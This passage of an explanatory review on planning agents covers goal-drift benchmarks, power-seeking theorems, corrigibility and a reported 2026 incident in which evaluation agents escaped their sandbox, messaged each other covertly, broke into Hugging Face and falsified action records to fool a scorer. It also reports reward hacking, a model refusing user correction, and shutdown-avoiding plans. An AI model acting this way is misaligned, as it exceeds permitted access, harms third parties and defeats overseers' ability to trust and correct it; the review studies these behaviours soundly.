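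A low score may arise because training taught the language model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The model may also lack the ability to see how the parts of a task fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the language models nearly always had the right approach, though some tasks needed a hint. They also found that the greater length of the larger tasks didn't explain the decline. The study left out language models trained for long reasoning because these often invented the simulator's replies. Its results, from spring 2025, are therefore weak evidence about the agents now in use.

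Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They mainly criticise a different method, which measures how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. Suppose a mouse in a maze runs towards a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three predict the same run. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse searching for some may look just like one wandering about. The result therefore depends on which goals the observer thought of and how precisely the observer described them.

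They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. Many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so a goal may have no recognisable form. But this experiment used raw weights, and researchers have had more success with a network's activity while it runs. In the Sokoban studies, for example, researchers could use probes to predict which way the player would push a box, although such a plan isn't the same as a goal.

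Rajcic and Søgaard concede that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory separate ability from goal-directedness. The objection about describing goals is also weaker for this method, because the experimenters state the goal and measure the result in centimetres. But the experimenters still choose which capabilities count as relevant. If a language model knew a better way to compare blocks that they hadn't tested, the formula would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so an agent that works carelessly because it is indifferent to that goal gets the same score as one that works carelessly because it is pursuing a different goal.

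## What language-model agents do when goals or constraints change

Most tests of planning fix the task at the start. In practice, the task often changes while the agent is working, and the right response depends on the kind of change. If the hospital robot finds a corridor blocked, it should revise its plan but keep its goals. If the ward cancels its linen order and asks for blankets instead, the robot should switch to the new goal. If a visitor complains that a robot ought to be fetching tea for patients, the robot should keep its goals and continue.

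An agent can be good at resisting changes it should ignore but bad at accepting legitimate ones, or the reverse. If a delivery robot ignores everything it hears after leaving the depot, a visitor can't talk it out of a delivery, but the ward can't cancel one either. A robot that obeys the latest message will accept every cancellation, but it will also act on every complaint.

### Revising a plan as constraints appear

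*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten language models revise plans for 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task has hidden constraints, about 41 on average at medium difficulty. Some concern the world (there is no iron in the house) and others concern the user (who worries about tools that produce high heat). The model proposes a plan in words, and a simulated user reveals only the constraints that this plan violates. The model then revises the plan. A run ends when a plan violates nothing, when the model runs out of turns, or when two plans in a row violate only constraints the model already knows about.

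A plan can satisfy every constraint and still leave the suit wrinkled. Three language models therefore grade each plan from 1 to 5 on whether the tools are available, whether they would physically work as described, whether the plan achieves the task and whether it is safe. A correct plan needs an average of at least 4 on each. The results for seven of the models at medium difficulty were:

| Model | Plan satisfies all constraints | Plan is also good enough | Repeated violations per task |
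|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.58% | 67.75% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.34% | 61.89% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.23% | 43.32% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.97% | 35.53% | 1.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.21% | 34.53% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.71% | 29.32% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.13% | 17.92% | 0.80 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more PDDL tasks than any of the classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, was the best at satisfying constraints here. But only about 38% of its constraint-satisfying plans were good enough, compared with 76% of GPT-5's. Its average grade for achieving the task was 4.06, just above the pass mark, so its low accuracy may depend heavily on where that mark is set.

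Across all ten models, runs averaged 0.8 repeated violations, and about 18% ended early because the model kept breaking constraints it had been told about. Forgetting explains only part of this. When Liu and colleagues listed every known constraint in the prompt at each turn, the share of plans that satisfied them all typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Telling a model which grades were too low raised accuracy by about 10 points over several revisions, but the share of plans that satisfied all constraints fell by 20 to 40 points. The models seem to have fixed the fault they were told about and broken something else that had been right.

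The user's constraints were harder to satisfy than the physical ones, possibly because each rules out more options. "There is no iron" rules out one tool, while "no high heat" rules out the iron, the steamer and the hair dryer, and the model has to infer this. The tasks were carried out in text, so violations did no harm, but a robot that discovers constraints by breaking them may not be able to try again.

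### Switching when the user changes the task

When a user changes a request, the old version stays in the conversation. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks, including programming, arithmetic and database queries, into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The user might choose one programming language and later switch to another, for example. Each task also had a version that gave the final request in a single message.

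In the hardest conversations, the share of tasks with full marks fell from 59% to 18% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 61% to 22% for GPT-5.4 and from 63% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other five models had similar drops. Length alone doesn't explain the drops. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.78 with a single message, 0.47 in a conversation with changes and 0.73 in an equally long conversation where the user only confirmed the request. These users were unusually unhelpful, though, since they changed their minds many times and never summarised what they finally wanted.

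Zhang and colleagues then added a program that keeps a list of the current requirements and gives it to the language model before it answers. This raised the average score on medium conversations from 0.37 to 0.47. Supplying a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55, still well below the score for a single message. One reason may be that conclusions drawn from a requirement stay in the conversation after the requirement is withdrawn. STRIPS recorded what each derived fact depended on, but a language model's conversation contains no such record. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) similarly distinguishes failing to find the current version of a fact from having it in view but acting on an old one. Better retrieval can't fix the second problem.

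An agent that is already acting also has to continue from its current state. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted web agents about 60% of the way through a task. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 38% and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Most successes came within ten actions of the interruption. The agents in the comparison runs never received the new message, so the comparison shows that agents used the message, but not how much better they would have done with the whole request from the start.

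Noticing a new goal is also different from achieving it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), an older test of customer-service agents, counted an agent as having recovered from a change if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't pass the customer to a person. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but Claude scored higher on completing the tasks (69.9% against 59.5%). Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered from 48.6%.

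### Measuring goal drift

Goal drift is the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from the goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies it in a simulated hedge fund. In the system prompt, the operator tells the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. The fast-growing companies are the heavy emitters, so the agent can't do both. It receives news articles and emails that push it towards the other goal but never order it to change.

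Arike and colleagues compared the share of the budget that an agent put into the right stocks with its share in a run without pressure. If the shares are 60% and 80%, the drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, who used the same simulation with newer models, instead measured the portfolio at each time step t:

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

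Suppose an agent with a profit goal has $70 million in fast-growing stocks and $30 million in low-emission ones. Its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.3. When all the money is invested, the score equals the share in the wrong stocks, which here are the low-emission ones. The score returns to 0 if the agent corrects its portfolio, whereas the earlier measure adds up purchases over the whole run.

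All four models that Arike and colleagues tested drifted to some extent. When the prompt only stated the goal, final scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent to completely ignore the other goal reduced drift in every case. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, for example by describing pensioners who depended on the fund's returns.

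In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then switch to cutting emissions. It wasn't told when to switch, so it had to check the fund's size itself. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 quarters, and its only drift was a slight failure to sell old holdings. The other models also did worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

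### Newer models, and the drift they inherit

By early 2026 simple pressure had largely stopped working in this simulation. Menon and colleagues gave agents a profit goal and 30 quarters of critical emails and news, and every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift. They then made the test harder in four ways:

- **Takeover.** The model continues from a record in which GPT-4o mini has already drifted for 30 quarters.
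- **Goal switching.** The model cuts emissions for 32 quarters, then has to recognise that it should pursue profit.
- **Goal reversal.** After 15 quarters of pursuing profit, the researchers rewrite the system prompt to demand lower emissions, without telling the model that anything has changed.
- **Contradictory instructions.** The system prompt demands profit, and a user message straight after it demands lower emissions.

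| Model | Takeover | Goal switching | Goal reversal | Contradictory instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Low drift | Adopts new goal | Always follows system prompt |
| GPT-5 mini | Recovers | Low drift | Adopts new goal | Always follows system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually sees the right goal, pursues it poorly | Low drift | Adopts new goal | Mostly follows user |
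| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Low drift | Adopts new goal | Mostly follows user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually sees the right goal, pursues it poorly | Notable drift | Mostly adopts new goal | Follows system prompt more often than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Notable drift | Keeps old goal | Mostly follows user |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Notable drift | Keeps old goal | Mostly follows system prompt |

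Qwen3-235B held its goal under pressure but kept pursuing the old goal after the reversal. Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the new goal at once, but when it took over from GPT-4o mini, it continued that model's drift. When Menon and colleagues combined a takeover with the 32-quarter goal switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

The takeover results come from one drifting record. The researchers ran it ten times with each model, and results varied a good deal between runs. The models are all from 2025, so the table is a better guide to which abilities a model can have without the others than to how current agents rank.

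Menon and colleagues repeated several tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones whatever their condition. They measured drift as the share of possible patient pairs in the wrong order, and applied pressure through reports of deaths and threats of prosecution. Most models resisted the pressure, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did not. Inherited drift was much weaker than in the hedge fund, possibly because sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. A drift score of zero isn't obviously good in this test, because it requires the agent to treat an insured patient with a sprained wrist before an uninsured patient who is dying.

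### Why agents drift

The data best support two explanations, imitation of the earlier record and failure to undo earlier actions. The best evidence for imitation is the takeover test, in which models that had resisted 30 quarters of pressure gave in after reading a record of another agent giving in. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also moved further towards the wrong stocks after taking over, so their scores don't merely reflect the portfolio they inherited.

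Arike and colleagues tested imitation more directly in the older models. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the instructions explains little of the drift. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They call this result only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift weren't statistically significant. Copying random strings also differs from copying a goal. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped following its own record of 15 quarters as soon as the system prompt changed.

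Much of the drift after a goal switch comes from agents failing to undo past actions. Suppose an agent puts $10 million a quarter into low-emission stocks for 32 quarters, then buys only fast-growing stocks for ten quarters and sells nothing. If prices stay the same, $320 million of its $420 million is still in the wrong stocks, so its drift score is 0.76 even though every purchase since the switch was right. With a first phase of 16 quarters, the score would be 0.62. A longer first phase can therefore raise the score even if the agent follows its new goal just as closely. In the combined takeover and goal switch, most models bought stocks that fit the new goal but didn't sell their old holdings. In an ordinary goal-switching run, Qwen3-235B identified two old holdings as "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because nobody had explicitly told it to sell.

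Ambiguous instructions could also cause such behaviour. Menon and colleagues compared prompts with and without a sentence saying that the budget included money already invested. GPT-5 mini consistently reached zero drift only when the prompt included this sentence. The other models changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse with it.

The results give little support to the idea that agents drift because they rank system instructions too low. Qwen3-235B mostly followed the system prompt when a user contradicted it, but drifted in several other tests. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, yet resisted pressure in the hedge-fund test. An instruction hierarchy determines which of two explicit orders an agent should follow, but the emails contain no order, and an inherited record looks like the agent's own past decisions.

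Values from training may also matter. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve requests in a row and a standing instruction, such as to favour speed over repeated security checks. The code contained comments arguing against the instruction. GPT-5 mini, which had been steady in the hedge-fund test, obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it was violating the instruction in every run. It did not drift comparably when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave way more readily when the comments appealed to privacy or to the danger of storing passwords in code, but it hardly drifted in the speed test. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in the opposite direction on privacy, exporting personal records that it had been told to anonymise. An agent's steadiness in one setting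 is therefore weak evidence that it will be steady in another where it is pressed to act on a value it was trained to protect.

Some constraints may fade without any pressure. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents increasingly broke prohibitions as conversations grew longer, while continuing to meet requirements such as starting each reply with a status line. Imitation could explain the difference, because each status line gives the agent an example to copy in its next reply, while avoiding a forbidden word adds no such example to the conversation. An operator who checks only the status line would think the instructions were still working.

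Asking an agent to state its instructions is also an unreliable way to check whether it is following them. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) uses the term "knows-but-violates" for runs in which a language model restates its constraints correctly and breaks them anyway. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the right goal in the hedge fund but pursued it poorly. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, however, the models that drifted most also tended to state the wrong goal at the end, so asking sometimes does reveal the problem.

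### When holding firm is a fault

Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that never drifts from its goal may lack corrigibility, the disposition to let authorised people correct, redirect or stop it. They add that agents currently struggle to hold a goal over a long task, which limits how far they could pursue a deceptive one. Training that removes drift would also remove this limit.

In the reversal test, a model passed if its average drift from the old profit goal was above 0.8 after the prompt changed. The same score would have been an almost complete failure if the model had drifted under pressure from emails. The formula measures how far a portfolio is from a goal, so someone has to decide separately which goal applies.

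When the user's instructions contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 disregarded the user in every run, which counts as a success because the system prompt has priority. But if the user were the fund's director correcting a mistake in that prompt, the same behaviour would mean refusing correction. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning justified such a refusal by citing its duty to the fund and its investors.

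*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats the distinction between acceptable adaptation and goal drift as an open problem. An agent that changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence may look the same as one that has misread its orders. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know what the agent learned and who had the authority to change the goal.

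The hospital could have its robot accept new goals only through the ward's ordering system. The robot could then ignore visitors and still respond to cancellations, and it wouldn't have to judge how persuasive a message was. But anyone who got into the ordering system could redirect the robot, and it would ignore a nurse who called out a correction in the corridor.

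## Why a planning agent's behaviour is hard to predict

If an agent can reach its goal, you can predict from that goal how its work will end, but not which route it will take. The hospital robot's three goals don't specify which ward it visits first, so a nurse at A can't tell from them when her medicine will arrive. With eight wards and enough charge to visit them in any order, the robot would have 40,320 possible routes.

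A robot's route can be hard to predict even when the robot doesn't behave randomly. An operator could predict the route exactly by running a copy of the robot's planner, but the copy would need the same model, sensor readings and rule for settling ties. If the robot detects a closed corridor that is missing from the copy's data, the prediction fails. Language-model agents are even harder to predict this way because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may write two different plans for the same task.

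### Small changes that reverse a plan

An agent's choice can change abruptly even when the values behind it change gradually, as when the robot gives up the linen because returning to the depot has become worth more than 7 points. A plan can also reverse without the agent giving up any goal. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every unit of driving before the medicine arrives, and w points for every unit before the linen arrives:

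- D-A-B-D loses 4 + 7w points.
- D-B-A-D loses 8 + 5w points.

The two routes lose the same number of points when w is 2. If w is 1.9, going to A first loses 17.3 points and going to B first loses 17.5, so the robot goes to A first. If w is 2.1, the losses are 18.7 and 18.5, so it goes to B first and the medicine takes twice as long to arrive.

In both cases the better route scores only 0.2 points higher. Near such a tipping point, the two best plans always have nearly equal scores, however much they differ in ways the score doesn't measure. An operator who knows w only roughly can predict the robot's score quite well and still send the nurse to the wrong ward.

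### Side effects

A goal leaves open everything it doesn't mention. If a robot's model contains 100 yes-or-no facts and its goals specify three of them, about 10²⁹ different final states satisfy the goals. The robot may be unable to reach most of these states, but nothing in the goals makes the planner choose a harmless one from those it can reach.

Suppose a vase stands in the corridor between A and B, and steering around it uses 4 units of charge instead of 3. Both routes that meet all three goals include that corridor and leave no charge to spare, so every valid plan has the robot knock the vase over, and a validator will approve it. The robot is working as designed. Its instructions give the vase no value, so even a tiny saving in charge would justify breaking it.

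The designer could make "vase upright" a hard goal. The planner would then report that no plan exists, and the staff could decide what to give up. But this protects only the things the designer thought to list.

A more general remedy is to penalise side effects without naming each one. The researcher Alexander Turner developed a method for this called attainable utility preservation. The agent has a set of additional goals that it doesn't pursue, and it loses points whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. If one of these goals is "carry the vase to ward A", breaking the vase reduces its attainable value from, say, 10 to 0. At half a point per unit of change, the robot loses 5 points, so with a larger battery it would spend one more unit to go around the vase. The penalty also applies to gains in ability, which discourages the agent from collecting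 resources it doesn't need. The designer still has to choose the additional goals and the size of the penalty, and if the penalty is too large, the robot may do nothing.

### Routes the designer never considered

A planner may examine thousands of plans, usually far more than its designer imagined, so it can choose one the designer did not expect. Some of these unexpected plans rely on errors in the agent's model of its environment and fail when the agent tries them. Others work as predicted but have results that the designer did not want and the goal did not rule out.

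OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. The post also describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. It found a weakness in the testing interface, obtained the original package and copied it into its answer, which earned a high reward. Both agents learned their behaviour through training rather than through an explicit search over plans, but the designer of a planning agent faces the same difficulty. The score is a proxy for what the designer wants, and it can become a poor one when the agent takes a route that nobody had considered.

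### Instrumental convergence

An observer may be able to predict some of an agent's subgoals without knowing its final goal. Spare battery charge would help the hospital robot deliver medicine, collect laundry or do almost anything else. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently capable agents would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and preserve their goals, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies.

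The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain subgoals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this idea instrumental convergence. If he is right, even an agent with a harmless goal could compete with people for resources or resist being switched off.

The argument that agents tend to seek power rested on examples for years, until *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of it, using Markov decision processes. A small example illustrates the central idea. An agent can go left, to a single end state, or right, where it can choose among three. Each end state has a value drawn independently from the same range, such as 0 to 1, and the agent wants to finish in the best one. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so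 going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

The same result follows without any random draw. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to four end states. The highest value is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. For any reward function, they consider every way of rearranging which states get which rewards and count how many rearranged versions favour each action. If the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, at least as many versions favour the side with more options as favour the other side.

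"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by the average value an agent could obtain from a state under many different reward functions. If the value of each end state is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one end state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two gets 2/3. Keeping options open therefore counts as seeking power, even if the agent never controls anyone.

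An agent that is switched off usually enters a single end state and can reach no others. In Pac-Man, for example, if a ghost catches the player right away, the game ends at one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Turner and colleagues conclude that for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid being shut down. This result depends on the agent looking ahead, because an agent that maximises only its next reward is equally likely to take either of two first steps if their rewards come from the same distribution.

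The theorem also implies that, in a room with a vase, most reward functions make it optimal not to break the vase immediately, since breaking it removes options. But the hospital robot has one particular goal, which may be an exception, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid breaking the vase there.

### Does the theorem apply to trained agents?

The probability of 3/4 depends on treating the four end states alike. If the hospital places a high value on the robot being parked at the depot and switched off, the robot will go there however many alternatives it has. The probability also depends on which outcomes the model treats as separate. Three end states that differ only in the position of a trolley would have practically the same value for most hospital goals, so they would count as one and the probability would fall towards 1/2.

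Neither designers nor training produces goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good ones. But they say it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their proof covers only optimal policies in finite environments, though they expect its main conclusions to hold more widely. They also leave open when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others.

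In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines how much would follow if an agent's desires were random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or allow more choices later. He doesn't find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, and concludes that these biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. His objection would therefore remain even if somebody resolved the doubt about random goals.

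*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal is no longer failing to pursue something it wants. But a planning agent uses its current goals to compare futures, so a future in which it pursues something else will often score badly. The agent may therefore protect its goals even if rationality doesn't require it to.

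Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises a different objection, that an agent will not necessarily pursue something that would help it reach its goal. The hospital robot could make more deliveries with ten batteries, but it may have no way to get them, or may lose more time fetching them than they would save.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents power as a convergent subgoal but suggests that this may not help much in predicting what an agent will do in ordinary situations. One option may give an agent more money and another more information, and no general notion of power determines which option gives it more power. The prediction is more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would be valuable for so many goals that the option offering it clearly ranks higher.

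Turner and Tadepalli answer part of the criticism in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They show that an agent needn't be optimal, or even sensible, as long as changing some setting can redirect it from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. One of their examples is a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1, and B otherwise. It maximises nothing, yet it chooses B for five of the six settings. The result doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses A, because changing the number can't redirect it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the mathematics to policies that fall slightly short of optimal. These results remove the assumption of perfect agents, but they still count settings equally, so they don't establish which settings training will produce.

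In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár argue that the rewards an agent receives in training rule out many possible goals, but that many others fit those rewards equally well. These remaining goals can assign different rewards to states the agent never reached in training. The paper considers an agent that must choose in a new situation between shutting down and continuing to a state it can revisit forever. Swapping the rewards of those two states gives a goal that fits the training rewards just as well.

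The swap doesn't affect both choices equally, because the agent collects the shutdown reward once and the other reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of x at every step is worth 10x in total:

| Shutdown reward | Reward per step for continuing | Total for continuing | Better choice | Better choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Shut down | Continue (10 against 0.05) |
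| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | Continue | Continue (5 against 0.2) |

Every goal that favours shutting down has a counterpart that favours continuing, but the reverse isn't true, so more of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. This answers the objection better than the original theorem did, because it considers only goals that fit the training instead of all imaginable goals. It still assumes that the agent learns a goal of this kind, and that training doesn't strongly favour the minority of goals that lead the agent to shut down.

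*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could even reinforce unwanted goals. An agent with such goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise anything else, and the high rewards it earned would reinforce the goals behind that behaviour. The argument is about future systems and no theorem supports it, but unlike the counting arguments, it includes a reason why training might select such goals.

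### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its instructions ruled out other methods. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

Many of the tasks were impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to exchange messages through a shared service. They also reached the internet, found exposed login credentials and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly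 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

The agents attacked Hugging Face even though they had already worked out how to produce the flags. They had read a public description of the test and believed that a scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. On an impossible task, no honest record could pass that check, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer and hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

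METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 of the participants in their written reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
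| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that the agents were looking for answers, and OpenAI still calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since OpenAI also describes how reasoning about the scorer kept agents working after they had the flag. METR's investigators had six days to go through more than a thousand very long records, and they warn that they didn't inspect these classifications in detail.

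Breaking into Hugging Face was clearly a subgoal for many of the agents. Nobody had asked for it, and they pursued it because they expected it to help with something else. In its technical report, OpenAI likewise calls the actions an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve their tasks. One agent that coordinated much of the group's work apparently lost interest in the attack when others found no connection between Hugging Face and the target programs. A planning agent should drop a subgoal that stops being useful, but METR notes that this agent's record ends soon afterwards and that it may have run out of budget.

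It is less clear whether the incident supports instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample aimed to get infrastructure or credentials, often with only a vague idea of how these would help. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering information and access that might be useful to the group. This looks like the general pursuit of resources that Omohundro described. But instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different final goals, and these agents had nearly the same one. About 95% of them also ran on the same internal research model, so their behaviour is closer to one case than to 700 independent ones.

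Another explanation is that an agent sought access because similar behaviour had been rewarded in training, without working out that access is useful for most goals. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems and search for hidden files had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had reinforced them. It also believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were meant to cooperate. It is hard to distinguish these explanations using the records, and METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

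The agents' attitude to their own survival fits the thesis only indirectly. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or make them fail, so that others could learn about the scorer. Other agents pressured them to volunteer. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own chance of a good score was probably close to zero and that the sacrifice was rational. If survival is valuable only as a means, an agent should give it up when something else serves its goal better. But the thesis doesn't explain why agents with separate tasks treated the group's success as a goal.

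The incident was partly predictable. OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. An observer who knew that the agents rarely gave up, and that many had impossible tasks, might have expected them to look for a way around the test, though probably not the one they found. The agents' behaviour also depended on the setting. When OpenAI later repeated such evaluations with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

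### Legible and explicable plans

An agent can make itself easier to predict by taking its observers into account. Behaviour is legible if observers can quickly tell which goal the agent is pursuing, and explicable if it matches what they would expect from an agent with that goal. The two can conflict because observers usually expect a direct path, which may reveal little about the agent's goal.

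Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa worked this out for moving robots in 2013. Their model of an observer assumes that robots prefer efficient paths. For each possible goal, the observer adds the cost of the path so far to the lowest remaining cost, and subtracts the lowest cost from the start. The larger this wasted cost, the less likely the goal:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−wasted cost)

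Suppose the hospital robot is crossing a lobby towards the left of two doors, each 10 units from its starting point. After 4 units straight towards the left door, it is 6 units from that door and 7 from the right one. It would have wasted no distance if it is going left and 1 unit if it is going right, so the observer gives the left door a probability of 73%. If the robot instead swings out to the left, after 4 units it may be 6.5 units from the left door and 8.4 from the right. It would then have wasted 0.5 units if it is going left and 2.4 if it is going right, so the left door's probability rises to 87%, but the whole trip takes 10.5 units instead of 10.

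In one experiment, people watched videos of a person, a robot or a moving point heading for one of two objects, and stopped each video when they felt sure which object it was. They recognised the goal sooner when the movement was exaggerated than when it was direct, even though the direct movement was closer to what they expected. Too much exaggeration, however, may make an observer think the robot is going somewhere else.

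Explicable planning starts from the plan that the observer expects. The agent looks for a plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × distance(π, expected plan)

where α determines how much efficiency the agent will give up to avoid surprising people. If the nurses expect the robot to visit the nearer ward first, it can choose D-A-B-D over D-B-A-D at no cost. But suppose it knows of a short cut to A that takes 3 units instead of 4, and the nurses don't. Taking the usual corridor would look normal and waste a unit. The robot could also take the short cut and tell the nurses about it, which corrects their expectations instead of changing the plan.

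On a shift that needs all 12 units, the robot can't spare even half a unit for a path that makes its goal clearer. Legibility also works only if the observer has considered the robot's real goal. A nurse trying to work out which of two doors the robot is heading for won't infer that it is looking for a power socket. An agent that can calculate what observers will infer could also use that calculation to mislead them.

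Operators of language-model agents can often read the agents' reasoning as well as watch their actions. Reading the reasoning would have helped in July, when the agents wrote openly about cheating and about acting outside their tasks. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it hadn't applied such monitoring to these evaluations. The record of actions was less reliable. METR found that about 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of their action records, apparently to test how to fool the scorer, but they showed little interest in altering their reasoning. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become harder to monitor, which weakens what had been the most informative evidence about these agents' plans.

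## Whether a planning agent can be stopped or redirected

An emergency button on the hospital robot could cut the power to its wheels. The robot's model contains only drives, deliveries and battery units, so its planner can't produce a plan that involves the button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) write in *Corrigibility* that problems arise only when an agent is capable enough to consider other options, such as disabling its shutdown code, blocking access to the button, manipulating its programmers or building other agents that have no button.

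Suppose the robot's model does include the button. Delivering the linen is worth 10 points, and there is a 30% chance that a nurse at the next junction will stop the robot, which would leave the linen on board and score 0. The expected score on the usual route is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. A detour that avoids the nurse loses 1 point, so it scores 9, and the robot takes the detour. This is the simplest case of instrumental convergence. The planner avoids a stop as it would avoid a closed corridor, because in its model a stop keeps the linen from reaching B, and this requires no fear of being switched off.

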